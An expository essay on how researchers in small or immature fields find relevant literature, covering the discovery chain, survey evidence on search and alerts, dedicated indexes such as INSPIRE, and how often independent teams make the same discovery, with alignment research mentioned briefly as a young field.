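# How researchers in small fields find relevant work, and how alignment research compares

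## How a paper reaches a reader, and what makes a field small or immature

A researcher in a field of about a hundred people wants to know whether anyone has already answered a question. She can search a database, follow the references in a paper she knows, read the field's newsletter, or write to the three colleagues most likely to know. If she finds nothing, the answer may still be in a report that no database covers, a paper that uses different terms, or one she skimmed and forgot.

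*Discovery* here means becoming aware of a relevant existing work by any route, not making a scientific discovery. *Literature awareness* is the resulting share of the relevant existing work that a researcher or group knows about. *Recall* is the share of all relevant items that one search finds. A researcher whose colleagues often tell her about papers can have high awareness even if her searches have low recall. Neither can be measured exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant work.

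Wilson, in *Models in information behaviour research*, traces information scientists' work on these questions to a Royal Society conference in 1948 and counts thousands of papers since. He adds that commentators complained throughout that researchers did not build on each other's work.

### The routes

A *pull channel* is a route the reader starts, such as a search. A *push channel* brings work to the reader unasked, such as a newsletter, an automatic alert, or an email from an author. In medicine, Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, use the same pair of terms. They class journal-scanning services that tell doctors about important new findings as "evidence-push", and meetings that start from a clinical question as "evidence-pull". A pull channel only helps readers who suspect there is something to find, while a push channel can also reach those who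 don't. But the sender chooses when a push channel delivers, and the timing may not suit the reader.

*Chaining* is a pull channel that starts from a paper the reader already has. Backward chaining follows the paper's references, and forward chaining looks for later papers that cite it. As Bates points out in *Speculations on Browsing, Directed Searching, and Linking*, forward chaining requires a citation index, a database of who has cited whom. Chaining is precise, but it misses any paper that cites nothing the reader knows and that nobody she reads has cited. It also misses much *grey literature*, meaning work outside journals and conference proceedings, such as blog posts, forum posts and reports. Where a citation index covers only journals, forward chaining won't find forum posts.

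### The chain from storage to citation

For a work to end up in a reader's reference list, five things have to happen in order. It has to be somewhere she can access it. A search or a message has to bring it up. She then has to notice it in the list or inbox, recognise that it bears on her question, and cite it.

In medicine, Scott and Glasziou describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between research and a healthier patient, from the clinician learning of a finding to the patient taking the treatment. Clinicians and patients report that, on average, they routinely follow no more than a third of the recommendations in evidence-based guidelines. If each of the seven steps kept 85% of what reached it, only 32% would get through, so a rate this low doesn't require a large loss at any one step.

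The same arithmetic applies to a paper and a reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance the paper is reachable is 0.9, that something brings it up is 0.6, that she notices it is 0.5, and that she recognises its relevance is 0.7, where each figure assumes the earlier steps happened. The chance that all four happen is the product, 0.189, or about 19%.

| Link | Invented chance | Repairs that act on it | Overall chance if this link never failed |
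|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 0.9 | Free copies; an archive for grey literature | 21.0% |
| Brought up | 0.6 | Better indexing; searches that try synonyms; alerts | 31.5% |
| Noticed | 0.5 | Shorter lists; better timing; a familiar name | 37.8% |
| Recognised | 0.7 | Shared terms; a sentence on why the work matters to this reader | 27.0% |

A perfect archive would raise the share of relevant works the reader finds by only two percentage points. Perfect noticing would raise it by nineteen, though she would still miss more than six in ten. It therefore helps to know which link is weak before deciding what to fix, because a project that perfectly fixes the wrong one can leave her finding almost no more than before.

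Alert emails give a sense of how much a real repair might help. *From Who You Know to What You Read* (Kang, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-month experiment with over 7,000 users of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Some of the emails included a line linking a recommended paper to an author the user had some connection with, for instance that John Doe had written three papers the user had cited. Click-through rates for those emails were 28% higher than for ordinary ones. If noticing improved by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.64, the 19% in the example would become 24%. That is a generous estimate, since a click is only a rough sign of noticing and doesn't measure what the reader made of the paper afterwards.

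The simple chain also leaves out second chances. Suppose a colleague's email offers another route to the same work, with the same odds that it arrives, that she notices it and that it makes sense to her. If the two routes fail independently, her chance rises from 19% to 34%, slightly more than a search engine that never missed anything would give her on its own. If she fails to recognise the work for a reason that applies both times, such as unfamiliar terms, her chance rises to 32%. If the colleague found the work in the same index she searches, the second route may add very little.

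The last link differs from the others because a reader can know a work is relevant and still not cite it. Suppose she cites 80% of the relevant work she recognises. The reference then appears in 15% of cases. A *citation gap* is the absence of citations where earlier work is relevant. Here it covers 85% of cases, made up of 81% where she never made the connection and 4% where she did but didn't cite the work. Counting missing references gives only the 85% total and doesn't separate the two causes.

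### Small and immature are different properties

A *small field* is a research area with so few active people, roughly tens to a few hundred, that many of them know each other. A *preparadigmatic*, or immature, field has no agreed problems, methods, standards or vocabulary. New fields tend to be both small and immature, so it's easy to blame one property for trouble that the other causes.

The idea of a preparadigmatic stage comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, in his original sense, is a past achievement that a community accepts as the foundation for further work. It is impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Before a field has a paradigm, several competing schools argue about which problems and methods are legitimate, mostly without reaching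 agreement.

Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes how people work in a field before it has a paradigm. Before Newton, each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and chose supporting observations fairly freely because there was no standard set of phenomena that everyone had to explain. Without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a subject look about equally relevant, so people leave out some that later turn out to matter. Almost none of the early compilations on electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because the writers thought the bounce was a mechanical effect. A reader looking for evidence of electrical repulsion in those books would have found very little, even with better access or search.

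Kuhn writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters, even though most of them read each other's work. This suggests that the electricians were few and well informed about each other but still had no paradigm, so reading the literature is not enough by itself to produce agreement.

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised this account. He now thought that the schools of the early period also have paradigms, but that only the kind a mature field has identifies solvable puzzles and gives clues to solving them. The label "preparadigmatic" is therefore slightly misleading, though the condition it describes remains part of the revised account.

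The same postscript implies that a small field can be mature. Kuhn's basic unit of science is a community of specialists with similar training who have read the same technical literature. He guesses that such communities typically have perhaps a hundred members, sometimes far fewer. To find them, he suggests looking at who attends special conferences, who receives drafts before publication and who cites whom. These are traces of what sociologists call an invisible college, an informal network that exchanges work outside formal publication. If he is right, a community of a hundred people is normal in a mature science.

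Transcendence theory is a branch of number theory that studies numbers like pi that solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Few people work on it, but it belongs to mathematics, whose first firm paradigms Kuhn dates to prehistory. The question of whether someone has proved a particular number transcendental has a fixed meaning, because everyone in the branch shares a definition of "transcendental" and agrees on what a proof is. The reviewing databases that serve all of mathematics also cover the branch, so its few specialists can use a large discipline's index.

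Computational social science, which applies computational methods to social questions, is nearly the opposite case. It has grown quickly and draws people from several disciplines, but its literature is still hard to find despite the field's size. To study its emergence between 1990 and 2021, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Division to Unity*, trained a classifier on papers from venues devoted to the field. This would be unnecessary if the field's papers all carried one reliable subject heading. Because the classifier learns from the core venues, it will presumably do worst on papers that share the field's questions but use none of its words. Research on AI alignment is another young field that people often describe as preparadigmatic.

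A field today can found a journal and a conference series while its members agree on very little, so having these institutions may not show that it is mature. Kuhn says that specialist journals and societies usually arrived with a group's first paradigm, but he limits the claim to the period before such things "acquired a prestige of their own". The text of a field's articles may be a better guide. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) measured consensus and the speed of discovery from the wording of published articles in eight disciplines, and found consistent differences between the "hard" sciences and the "soft" social sciences. Whole disciplines are far larger than a group of a hundred people, but the method at least measures maturity separately from size.

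### What each property might do to discovery

What follows are hypotheses, and some of them pull against each other.

Relevant work might be easier to find in a small field because there are few people to ask or follow. Bates conjectures that browsing and following citations will usually find everything in a new literature, which she compares to a very small town where nobody needs a map because everything is on one street. If she is right, a search engine should add little in a small field, and members should rarely miss each other's papers. Familiar names should also help readers more there. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, only 4% of recommendations could include a line about a familiar author, and that share should be far higher in a field where everyone knows everyone.

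Readers in small fields might also have attention to spare. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers correlates at only 0.25 from one year to the next in fields that publish 1,000 papers a year, compared with 0.74 in fields that publish 100,000. In the smaller fields, papers that reach the top 0.1% take a median of nine years to get there, which fits the idea that readers find them gradually through other papers' references. In the largest fields, most papers never reach the top 0.1%, and those that do get there in under a year.

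Part of the apparent effect of size is due to age, because fields tend to grow as they get older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans find that, after allowing for calendar year and subject, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of maturing. The headline figures imply a rise of roughly 0.25, so these adjustments remove well over half of the apparent effect. They also concede that small new fields may still be trying things out before they settle on a canon. A field of a hundred people may publish a hundred papers a year, so applying these findings to it means extrapolating.

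A small field, however, has few people to write surveys, maintain subject headings and review manuscripts. A reviewer who knows the earlier work is often the last person who can point out a missing reference. For *Modeling the Information-Seeking Behavior of Social Scientists*, Meho and Tibbo interviewed 60 scholars who study stateless nations such as the Kurds and the Tamils, mostly by email. They recruited from a pool of 212 authors, no more than 25 of whom studied any one nation. One scholar had to look under Morocco for work on Western Sahara and under Indonesia for work on East Timor, because the conventional subject headings followed the states. Most participants reported trouble getting hold of material. They came from established disciplines such as history and political science, so immaturity is not the obvious explanation. The sample was drawn from four large databases, so it excluded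 scholars whose work those databases missed.

Immaturity should hinder a paper's path to a reader mainly at two steps. When a field's terms are unstable, a search can miss a relevant paper, and a reader can fail to recognise that it is relevant even if the search finds it. Mature fields have this problem too, to some extent. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium was a molecule. Without hesitation, the chemist said yes and the physicist said no. But each had colleagues who would have given the same answer, whereas in an immature field two people at the same workshop can use a term differently.

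Scattered venues should make relevant work harder to find. Bates uses Bradford's law, which describes how articles on a subject are spread across journals. In her example, a core zone of 4 journals holds a third of the relevant articles, a second zone of 20 journals holds another third, and an outer zone of 100 journals holds the rest. A field with no journal of its own may have no core to browse. Readers also can't assume that articles outside the core are weaker. Bates cites a dissertation in which experts valued articles from all zones about equally when they didn't know which zone each article came from.

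Kuhn observes that writers in a field's early stages address books to anyone interested, whereas specialists in a mature field write brief articles that only their peers can read. Outsiders might therefore find it easier to recognise relevant work in an immature field than in transcendence theory.

Relevant work may be hardest to find when a field is growing fast. A field that doubles in a few years fills up with people who don't know whom to ask, and it becomes too large for asking around to be enough before it has indexes and settled terms. If so, researchers should miss more of each other's work during the growth than before it or well after it, once the indexes and terms are in place.

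## What researchers say about how they find papers

Most of the evidence about how researchers find papers comes from asking them, and publishers do much of the asking because they want to know what brings readers to their sites. Their surveys are large but combine all fields, so they can't be used to tell whether colleagues matter more as a source of papers in a field of a hundred people than in one of ten thousand. The surveys do show roughly how common each way of finding papers is, and how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

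In the summer of 2025, the publisher Springer Nature surveyed visitors to its websites and members of its research panel, and 3,825 people responded. Jarvis and Penny (2025) report the results in *Researchers' Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions*. The company gathered the data for internal use and shared the results with a panel of librarians. When asked how they typically discover research content, 65% of respondents chose specialist web search such as Google Scholar, 46% publishers' platforms, 41% library databases, 41% general search engines, 36% recommendations from colleagues, 23% AI tools and 20% social media. Respondents could choose any number of options, and they chose nearly three on average.

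Another Springer Nature survey from the same year gives a much higher figure for social media. Graham-Clare (2026), in *Community and trust matter more than ever on social media*, reports that 78% of more than 10,000 academics use social platforms to discover research content and news, compared with 20% in the other survey. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions. The larger survey counts LinkedIn and ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, as social platforms, and respondents use these two most for work. Someone who downloads papers from ResearchGate may not think of it as social media when "social media" is listed beside Google Scholar. Using a platform to find research "and news" is also a broader criterion than typically discovering research there. People who agree to answer a survey about social media also probably use it more than most. Jarvis and Penny did not mention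 AI in their invitation, to avoid the same kind of skew.

Estimates of AI use vary even more. The publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,000 researchers, and Digital Scholarship's *Elsevier* (2025) reports results. The research-promotion company Kudos surveyed 11,500 for a project on AI search, and NISO's *Taming the Crocodile Project Releases Phase I Report* (2026) announced the first results in July 2026. Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds* gives more figures.

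| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a search for information in an AI tool | 10% | Research Information, on Kudos |
| Typically discovering research content with AI tools, among other routes | 23% | Jarvis and Penny |
| Using AI tools to find and summarise the latest research | 61% | Digital Scholarship, on Elsevier |
| Using AI tools at least occasionally to discover relevant content | 75% | Jarvis and Penny |

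The 23% and the 75% come from the same questionnaire, so most people who use AI tools for this apparently don't consider it typical of how they work. Trust was also low, with 18% agreeing that they trust AI recommendations of research content, 42% disagreeing, and most of the rest neutral. AI use has probably risen since 2025, but measuring the change would require asking the same question each year.

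Kudos's headline is that AI mediates a third of discovery. To get that figure, Kudos adds the 10% of researchers who start in AI tools to the 25% who start in a general search engine, where an AI-written overview may appear above the results. The total therefore includes people who use a search engine but don't read the overview. But 40% of the researchers believed that humans create or curate these overviews, so some people who have found a paper through AI wouldn't know to report it.

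### How they found the last article

Asking about one recent occasion avoids some of these problems, because respondents don't have to decide what is typical. The publishing consultants Tracy Gardner and Simon Inger surveyed readers of scholarly publications six times between 2005 and 2021. From 2012 on, they asked whether readers had found the last article they accessed through a search, a link on social media, an emailed recommendation, a journal alert, or some other way.

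Search accounted for about 40 to 45% in the 2015 survey, which drew some 40,000 responses, according to a review by Roger Schonfeld on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Gardner and Inger (2018), in *How Readers Discover Content in Scholarly Publications*, put it at around 45% in a survey of nearly 11,000 people. UKSG's announcement of the 2021 results, *"How Readers Discover Content in Scholarly Publications, 2021" Renew Consultants Survey Results* (2021), gives around 45% again, from over 15,000 people. It also reports that search has grown over time, but any growth across these surveys has been small.

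Search is thus the most common single route, though researchers found more articles through the other routes combined. Gardner and Inger stress the dominance of search, but Schonfeld, who ran a separate survey of American academics, thought the combined share of the other routes was more important.

That finding is less certain than it looks, because the 55% for articles may include people who couldn't remember how they found the article. For online books, the 2018 survey reports about 45% for search, about 45% for all other routes, and 10% for people who couldn't remember. If the article figure includes a similar share of such people, search and all other routes would be about equal.

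When researchers say they found papers by searching, they include some that they first heard about another way. For example, a researcher might hear a colleague mention a paper at a workshop and then type its title into Google Scholar. In a survey of people who use arXiv, the main repository for physics preprints, about 14% said they rely on its daily mailing and then look up a particular article in the search box (Rieger, Steinhart and Cooper, 2016). Gardner and Inger describe academics who save the tables of contents that journals email them and later search the collection for articles they once skimmed. Both groups first learned of the papers by email, but might well say they found them by searching.

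Asking researchers how they found the last article they read also gives each respondent equal weight, however much they read. Researchers in a 2018 survey by Carol Tenopir and colleagues averaged almost 20 article readings a month, according to an abstract that Digital Scholarship reproduces. If the heaviest readers depend more on alerts, the answers understate the share of all reading that comes from alerts.

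The trends over time are harder to interpret because the sample changed. In 2005 and 2008, Gardner and Inger invited only people who had signed up for journals' table-of-contents alerts, which made alerts look popular. They recruited more widely for later editions. To compare all the years, they resampled the later responses to match the 2008 mix, which leaned towards life scientists in North America. For 2015, this meant using only about one in thirty responses from the humanities, so the thirteen-year trend contains little information about those fields.

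The decline of alerts between 2012 and 2018 doesn't depend on the early samples, and Schonfeld found it credible. Chemists had once found their last article through alerts as often as through searches, but alerts later fell behind. A survey not run by a publisher supports another of the trends. According to infoDOCKET's *Ithaka S+R Publishes Results of US Faculty Survey 2018* (2019), American academics still started their searches most often in specialist databases but were moving towards Google Scholar and general search engines.

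### Communities with an index of their own

High-energy physicists have had a dedicated index for half a century. They used to mail hundreds or even thousands of copies of a manuscript to colleagues when they submitted it to a journal, and a catalogue of these preprints grew into SPIRES. According to *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics* (2009), SPIRES covered the field's whole literature with citations, keywords and other details, while arXiv held the full text of nearly every published article.

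*Information Resources in High-Energy Physics* (Gentil-Beccot, Mele and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2007 survey of high-energy physicists, which received 2,115 responses from a community of about 20,000. Asked which information system they used most, 48% named SPIRES and 40% arXiv. Community services together accounted for 91% of answers, Google and Google Scholar for about 9%, and commercial databases and publishers' sites for around 0.1%. Researchers in most fields have to combine several incomplete sources, but these physicists could rely on two that worked almost as one, and many no longer distinguished between them.

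The share of respondents who mostly used Google or Google Scholar was 8% for finding articles by a given author, 20% for articles on a given subject, and about a third for theses. A complete index is thus most useful to people who already know what they are looking for. The survey suggests that more people use a broader search engine for subject searches because the community's own services cover less work outside the field. Researchers in a small field that borrows from its neighbours presumably need to search outside it more often.

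Google was the main system for 22% of newcomers (those with two years' experience or less), compared with 6% of those with more than ten years. There were only about 110 newcomers, so the 22% is around two dozen people. The difference could mean that a generation was leaving the community's services, or that people take a few years to learn about them.

The question asked only about information systems, so nobody could answer "my colleagues" or "a seminar". The 91% therefore shows which database the physicists preferred, but not how many papers they found through a database.

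Mathematicians also have a long-standing index, MathSciNet, but some still struggle to keep up. Gordon, Cameron and colleagues (2020) surveyed them for *Information Seeking Behaviors, Attitudes, and Choices of Academic Mathematicians*, and 28.6% said they were unsuccessful at staying current and could do better. They complained of too many papers and too little time, and were split between MathSciNet and Google. An index doesn't give them time to look for papers, and unless it also sends alerts, they have to look to find out what is new.

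Browsing one well-known place can partly fill that gap. In a survey by Rieger and colleagues, which drew 36,000 responses, 63% of those who started from arXiv's homepage looked through the lists of new or recent papers in a category. The same share used arXiv's search engine, though more than 70% of all respondents thought it important to improve the search. A small field could copy the list of new papers much more easily than the search index.

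Crépé-Renaudin, Kohls and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring continued operation of INSPIRE* that INSPIRE, the successor to SPIRES, has an entry for every relevant paper and receives about 25,000 visits a day. It merges the preprint and the published version of a paper into one record, so a citation to either counts once. The index is expensive to run, with about 15 full-time staff, including programmers, physicists who select papers, and librarians who correct the records. One founding laboratory withdrew in 2021 and the other sharply cut its contribution in 2024, partly because some member institutions had moved away from particle physics and could no longer justify paying for an index to it.

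With the same ratio of staff to researchers, a field of 200 people would have about six hours of staff time a week. That may be enough to keep a list of the field's papers current, since there are fewer to list, but not to build and run the software, which takes about as much work however few people use it. A small field would have to borrow a larger one's system or use something simpler.

### Following references, and deciding when to stop

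Surveys with fixed options give little information about the order in which people do things. Gardner and Inger also collected free comments, and several describe chaining. One respondent starts with the references of the paper they have open and moves from one to the next. Another finds the latest review of a subject and works through its references. A third avoids general topic searches until they have "a good mental map" of the area, and then searches only to catch what they have overlooked. This respondent's main difficulty is finding the right researchers to follow.

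This fits Bates's conjecture that browsing and chaining are enough in a small new literature. But if a field has two groups that don't cite each other, a newcomer whose first paper comes from one group will get a good picture of only that group's work. A topic search at the end might turn up the other group's papers, if she can guess the terms that group uses. One of Gardner and Inger's respondents reads experts' web pages and course syllabuses partly to collect search terms, which is sensible in any field whose terms haven't settled.

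Interview studies describe chaining as one part of a longer process. The information scientist David Ellis identified six activities among social scientists: starting, chaining, browsing, differentiating between sources, monitoring a field for new work, and extracting material from what they found. Meho and Tibbo applied this model to scholars who study stateless nations and had to extend it, adding networking among other activities. Their study is one of the few that look at people in a very small field. The addition of networking is consistent with the idea that personal contacts matter in such a field, but it doesn't show how many papers researchers find through them.

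People often stop searching when they keep seeing the same papers. One respondent to Gardner and Inger's survey opens every database they can think of and searches until the results repeat. Another asks leading researchers for recommendations, summarises the main ideas, then runs one more search to check for gaps.

Stopping when results repeat is reasonable if the searches are independent. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant papers and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the relevant papers, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the two searches found 23 of them, so recall is 92% and it makes sense to stop.

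If another 25 relevant papers use terms that neither search included, the overlap is the same but recall is only 46%. Repeated results show that a set of search terms is nearly exhausted, which in an immature field can happen long before the searcher has found most of the relevant papers. Asking someone from a different part of the field is a better check than searching another database, because that person is less likely to share the searcher's vocabulary.

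### How far to trust the answers

A survey's results can favour the route used to recruit its respondents. Springer Nature surveyed visitors to its own websites, and publishers' platforms ranked second among all routes. The physicists' survey appeared on SPIRES and in arXiv's daily emails, and SPIRES and arXiv came first. Rieger and colleagues advertised with a banner on arXiv, and 79% of respondents said they went to its homepage to find papers there. The physicists' result is the most robust of these, because the organisers also emailed members of large experiments and put a notice on a major journal's website for two weeks, yet almost nobody named a publisher's site.

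Gardner and Inger acknowledge similar problems with their survey. Publishers sent the invitations to people who had agreed to receive such emails, and only 1 to 3% responded. Schonfeld argued that the resulting bias had produced one of the main findings in 2015, that publishers' websites had become much more important as a place to start a search. He wrote that many publishers were seeing fewer searches on their sites and more traffic from outside. Gardner and Inger replied that the rise appeared among several publishers' contacts, and that readers can value a site without using its search box.

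They also pointed out that publishers' logs have faults too. As Gardner (2016) explains in a short article with the same title as the surveys, a log records the last site a reader came from, which may not be where she began. If she starts in a medical database and goes through her library's linking service, the publisher may see only the library. This is a good reason to doubt what logs show about where readers start, but it doesn't explain why searches on the publishers' own sites didn't rise. The 2021 edition, in a passage quoted by Scholastica, concedes that the popularity of publishers' sites is volatile, perhaps because the publishers supporting the survey change. Schonfeld was probably right about this finding.

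Logs are better at recording what people do once they reach a site. The 2009 study of high-energy physics used click data from SPIRES and found that physicists seldom read the journal version of a paper when they could open the preprint. Click data don't depend on anyone's memory, but they miss everything that happened away from SPIRES, including the conversation that may have sent the reader there. A diary in which researchers note each paper as it reaches them could capture activity both on and off the site, if they kept it up. Kudos plans to observe researchers directly in the next phase of its project, which could show whether people who say they seldom use AI overviews actually read them.

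Faulty memory may affect survey answers more than the surveys allow for. In *Anatomy of Scholarly Information Behavior Patterns*, Alhoori, Samaka and colleagues (2016) surveyed 156 researchers in the United States, most of them under 35. In an average week, 58% were unable to find again at least one or two articles they had already read. People who can't find a paper again may not accurately remember how they first found it.

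Researchers can't report papers they never found. Alhoori and colleagues came closest to measuring these misses by asking about papers that turned up too late. Most participants said they come across related articles that would have added value if cited in work they had already finished. The true number of missed papers is higher, since these are only the ones people later discovered. Researchers in a field with poor indexes might report few misses because they never find the missing papers. Counting the undiscovered papers requires someone who already knows they exist, such as a second team with the same result or a reader who can compare a reference list with the earlier literature.

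## How often independent teams make the same discovery

When two teams publish the same result at about the same time, usually neither knew what the other had found. In early 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine and at Leiden University each finished working out the structure of the same enzyme bound to its partner protein. They uploaded their results a week apart to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps new structures hidden until publication. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. Hill and Stein (2025) use this case in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to illustrate how they identify races between teams.

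This is *multiple discovery*, in which two or more teams reach the same result independently at about the same time. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1963), uses "multiples" more broadly, to include cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. Those cases are *rediscovery*, which is worth separating because it has a different remedy. A better search can turn up a paper from ten years ago, but no search would have shown the Leiden team a structure that the archive had not made public. Deliberate replication is also distinct, since the team knows about the earlier result and repeats the work to check it.

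### Why famous cases don't give a rate

Merton credits William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas with a 1922 list of about 150 independent discoveries and inventions. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?* that Merton's own later list had 264 cases and that one by Simonton, compiled by hand over a decade, had 1,434. But Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible, because they don't come from a complete set of ideas. A list of 1,434 cases would imply a rate of 29% among 5,000 discoveries and 0.03% among five million. Historians also look harder at famous discoveries, so they are more likely to find others who made them independently.

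In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those with a single discoverer are the exceptions that need explaining. This goes much further than the lists support. It is also hard to test, because people usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it. If a discovery has only one known discoverer, it might be that nobody else would have made it, or that other teams were working on it and stopped when they read the paper.

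Computer searches produce longer lists of simultaneous discoveries but still don't show how often they happen. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched the American Physical Society's journals for pairs of papers from the same year that later work uses in the most similar way. They found 18,417 candidate pairs and checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 had an independent counterpart, and another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. Because the 34 out of 80 measures how well the search works on very highly cited papers, it can't be read as the rate of multiple discovery in physics. The check also relied on authors acknowledging their rivals, so it would miss teams that never heard of each other.

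The lists may still provide some evidence of how unevenly multiples are spread. If every potential discovery attracted the same expected number of discoverers, the actual numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups of discoverers are very rare. Merton assumed this in his mathematical model. Li and colleagues found a much longer tail in four datasets. Their own dataset groups influential papers that displaced the same earlier paper, which two papers can do without making the same discovery. The historical lists probably favour cases with many discoverers. The Protein Data Bank is less affected by either problem and has the same long tail. An average rate may therefore describe few actual problems well, because most attract only one team while some attract many.

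### Attempts at a rate

The earliest serious attempt to measure this was a survey of American scientists in spring 1966, reported in *Competition in Science* (Hagstrom, 1974). According to Clancy, it covered 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said another scientist had published their discovery before them at least once, and 16% said this had happened more than once. Only 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their current project.

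Clancy uses this last figure to estimate the risk per project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and the risk is constant over a project's life, the 1.2% covers about half of the risk, so the total risk is around 2.5%.

Both assumptions are rough, and the result may be too low. Someone who had dropped a project after losing it would no longer call it current, and a respondent might not yet have heard about the rival paper. If rivals tend to appear late in a project, a survey taken halfway through would also count less than half of them. The career figure suggests a higher rate too. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one, and many of Hagstrom's respondents had presumably done fewer. But people looking back over a career may count looser kinds of overlap than they would for a current project.

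In structural biology, researchers can count independent discoveries without relying on anyone's memory. Journals require authors to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, so the archive includes finished projects that never became papers. Hill and Stein treated two structures as the same if their amino acid sequences were at least 50% similar. They counted a race when the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public, so the second team couldn't have copied it. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%, including the winners. A project's chance of losing a race was 2.9%.

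Hill and Stein's figure is close to Clancy's 2.5%, but the agreement is partly luck. Hill and Stein count only races in which both teams had finished, and their main figures also leave out near ties and some very complex proteins. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulate results before journal publication. In a field where people post drafts, more researchers would probably learn about a rival before finishing.

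Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance of losing a very promising project to another team between submission and publication. Their average guess was 27%, but the rate for comparable projects in the archive is 8%. Hill and Stein suggest that respondents may have counted broader kinds of overlap, such as a paper that makes a similar point about the same protein.

Evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health, is the only fairly small field with an estimate of how often teams make the same discovery. For *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues collected 6,456 papers by people in the field's international directory and by contributors to two textbooks. They looked for technical words that were new to the collection and stayed in use. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new words appeared between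 2007 and 2011 and reappeared in at least one later year. For 197 of these words (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year.

That figure is almost certainly too high as a rate of multiple discovery. It includes authors who used a new word in two of their own papers. Painter and colleagues checked for this in five words that recurred every year, and reduced 22 papers to 19 independent events, mainly because four of the papers on "epigenome" came from one group. A more serious problem is that papers can share a word without sharing a result. The papers that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009 include one on rat lungs and one on diet and metabolic syndrome in Samoa. Painter and colleagues measured how often several people bring the same concept into a field at once, but people who do this haven't necessarily wasted their time.

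Other methods give far lower figures, mostly because few cases can qualify. Clancy describes a study in which Bikard looked for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. Bikard found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or about 0.04%. But each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full text. If only one paper in a hundred met those conditions, the same count would imply nearly 4%. The method also misses simultaneous discoveries for which one team received most of the citations. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first make up about 0.02% of granted applications, but they arise only when both parties file and the office notices.

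For a typical project with a well-defined answer, roughly 2 to 5% seems a reasonable estimate of the risk that another team will make the same discovery. The risk will be higher for questions that everyone considers important. Papers on proteins in Hill and Stein's races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy cites another of their analyses, in which the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

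Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. Merton's claim may therefore hold for discoveries that many researchers are pursuing, but not for most others.

None of these rates applies easily to an immature field. Hill and Stein chose structural biology because two papers on the same protein answer the same question in much the same way. They contrast it with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage can use such different methods and settings that neither makes the other redundant. Where researchers don't agree on what the questions are, partial overlap is probably common and exact duplication rare.

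### Field size and concentration of interest

Suppose 100 groups each pick one of 1,000 equally attractive questions at random, without knowing what the others have picked. Each of the other 99 groups has a 999 in 1,000 chance of picking a different question from a given group, so the chance that they all do is 0.999 to the power of 99, or about 91%. A given group therefore has about a 9% chance of picking the same question as at least one other. With only 50 questions, that chance rises to about 86%.

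| Groups | Questions | How groups choose | Chance that a group overlaps with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | All questions equally attractive | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | All questions equally attractive | 9.5% |
| 100 | 50 | All questions equally attractive | 86.5% |
| 10 | 5 | All questions equally attractive | 86.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | Half the groups, on average, choose among the same 20 questions | 48.4% |

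The risk of duplication depends on the number of groups per question, so a small field isn't automatically safer than a large one. Concentration of interest can matter as much as size. The last row still has 1,000 questions, but the overall risk is the same as with 150 equally attractive ones. A group working on one of the 20 popular questions has a 92% chance that at least one other group is working on it too, compared with 5% for a group working on any other question. A small field whose members read the same few agenda-setting papers could easily end up in this position.

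The groups in the example don't talk to each other. Suppose instead that any two groups with the same question have a 50% chance of finding out in time for one of them to switch. The risk then falls from 9% to 5% with 1,000 questions, but only from 86% to 63% with 50, ignoring any new overlaps that switching creates. Better communication about work in progress therefore removes about half of the risk where interest is spread out and much less where it is concentrated.

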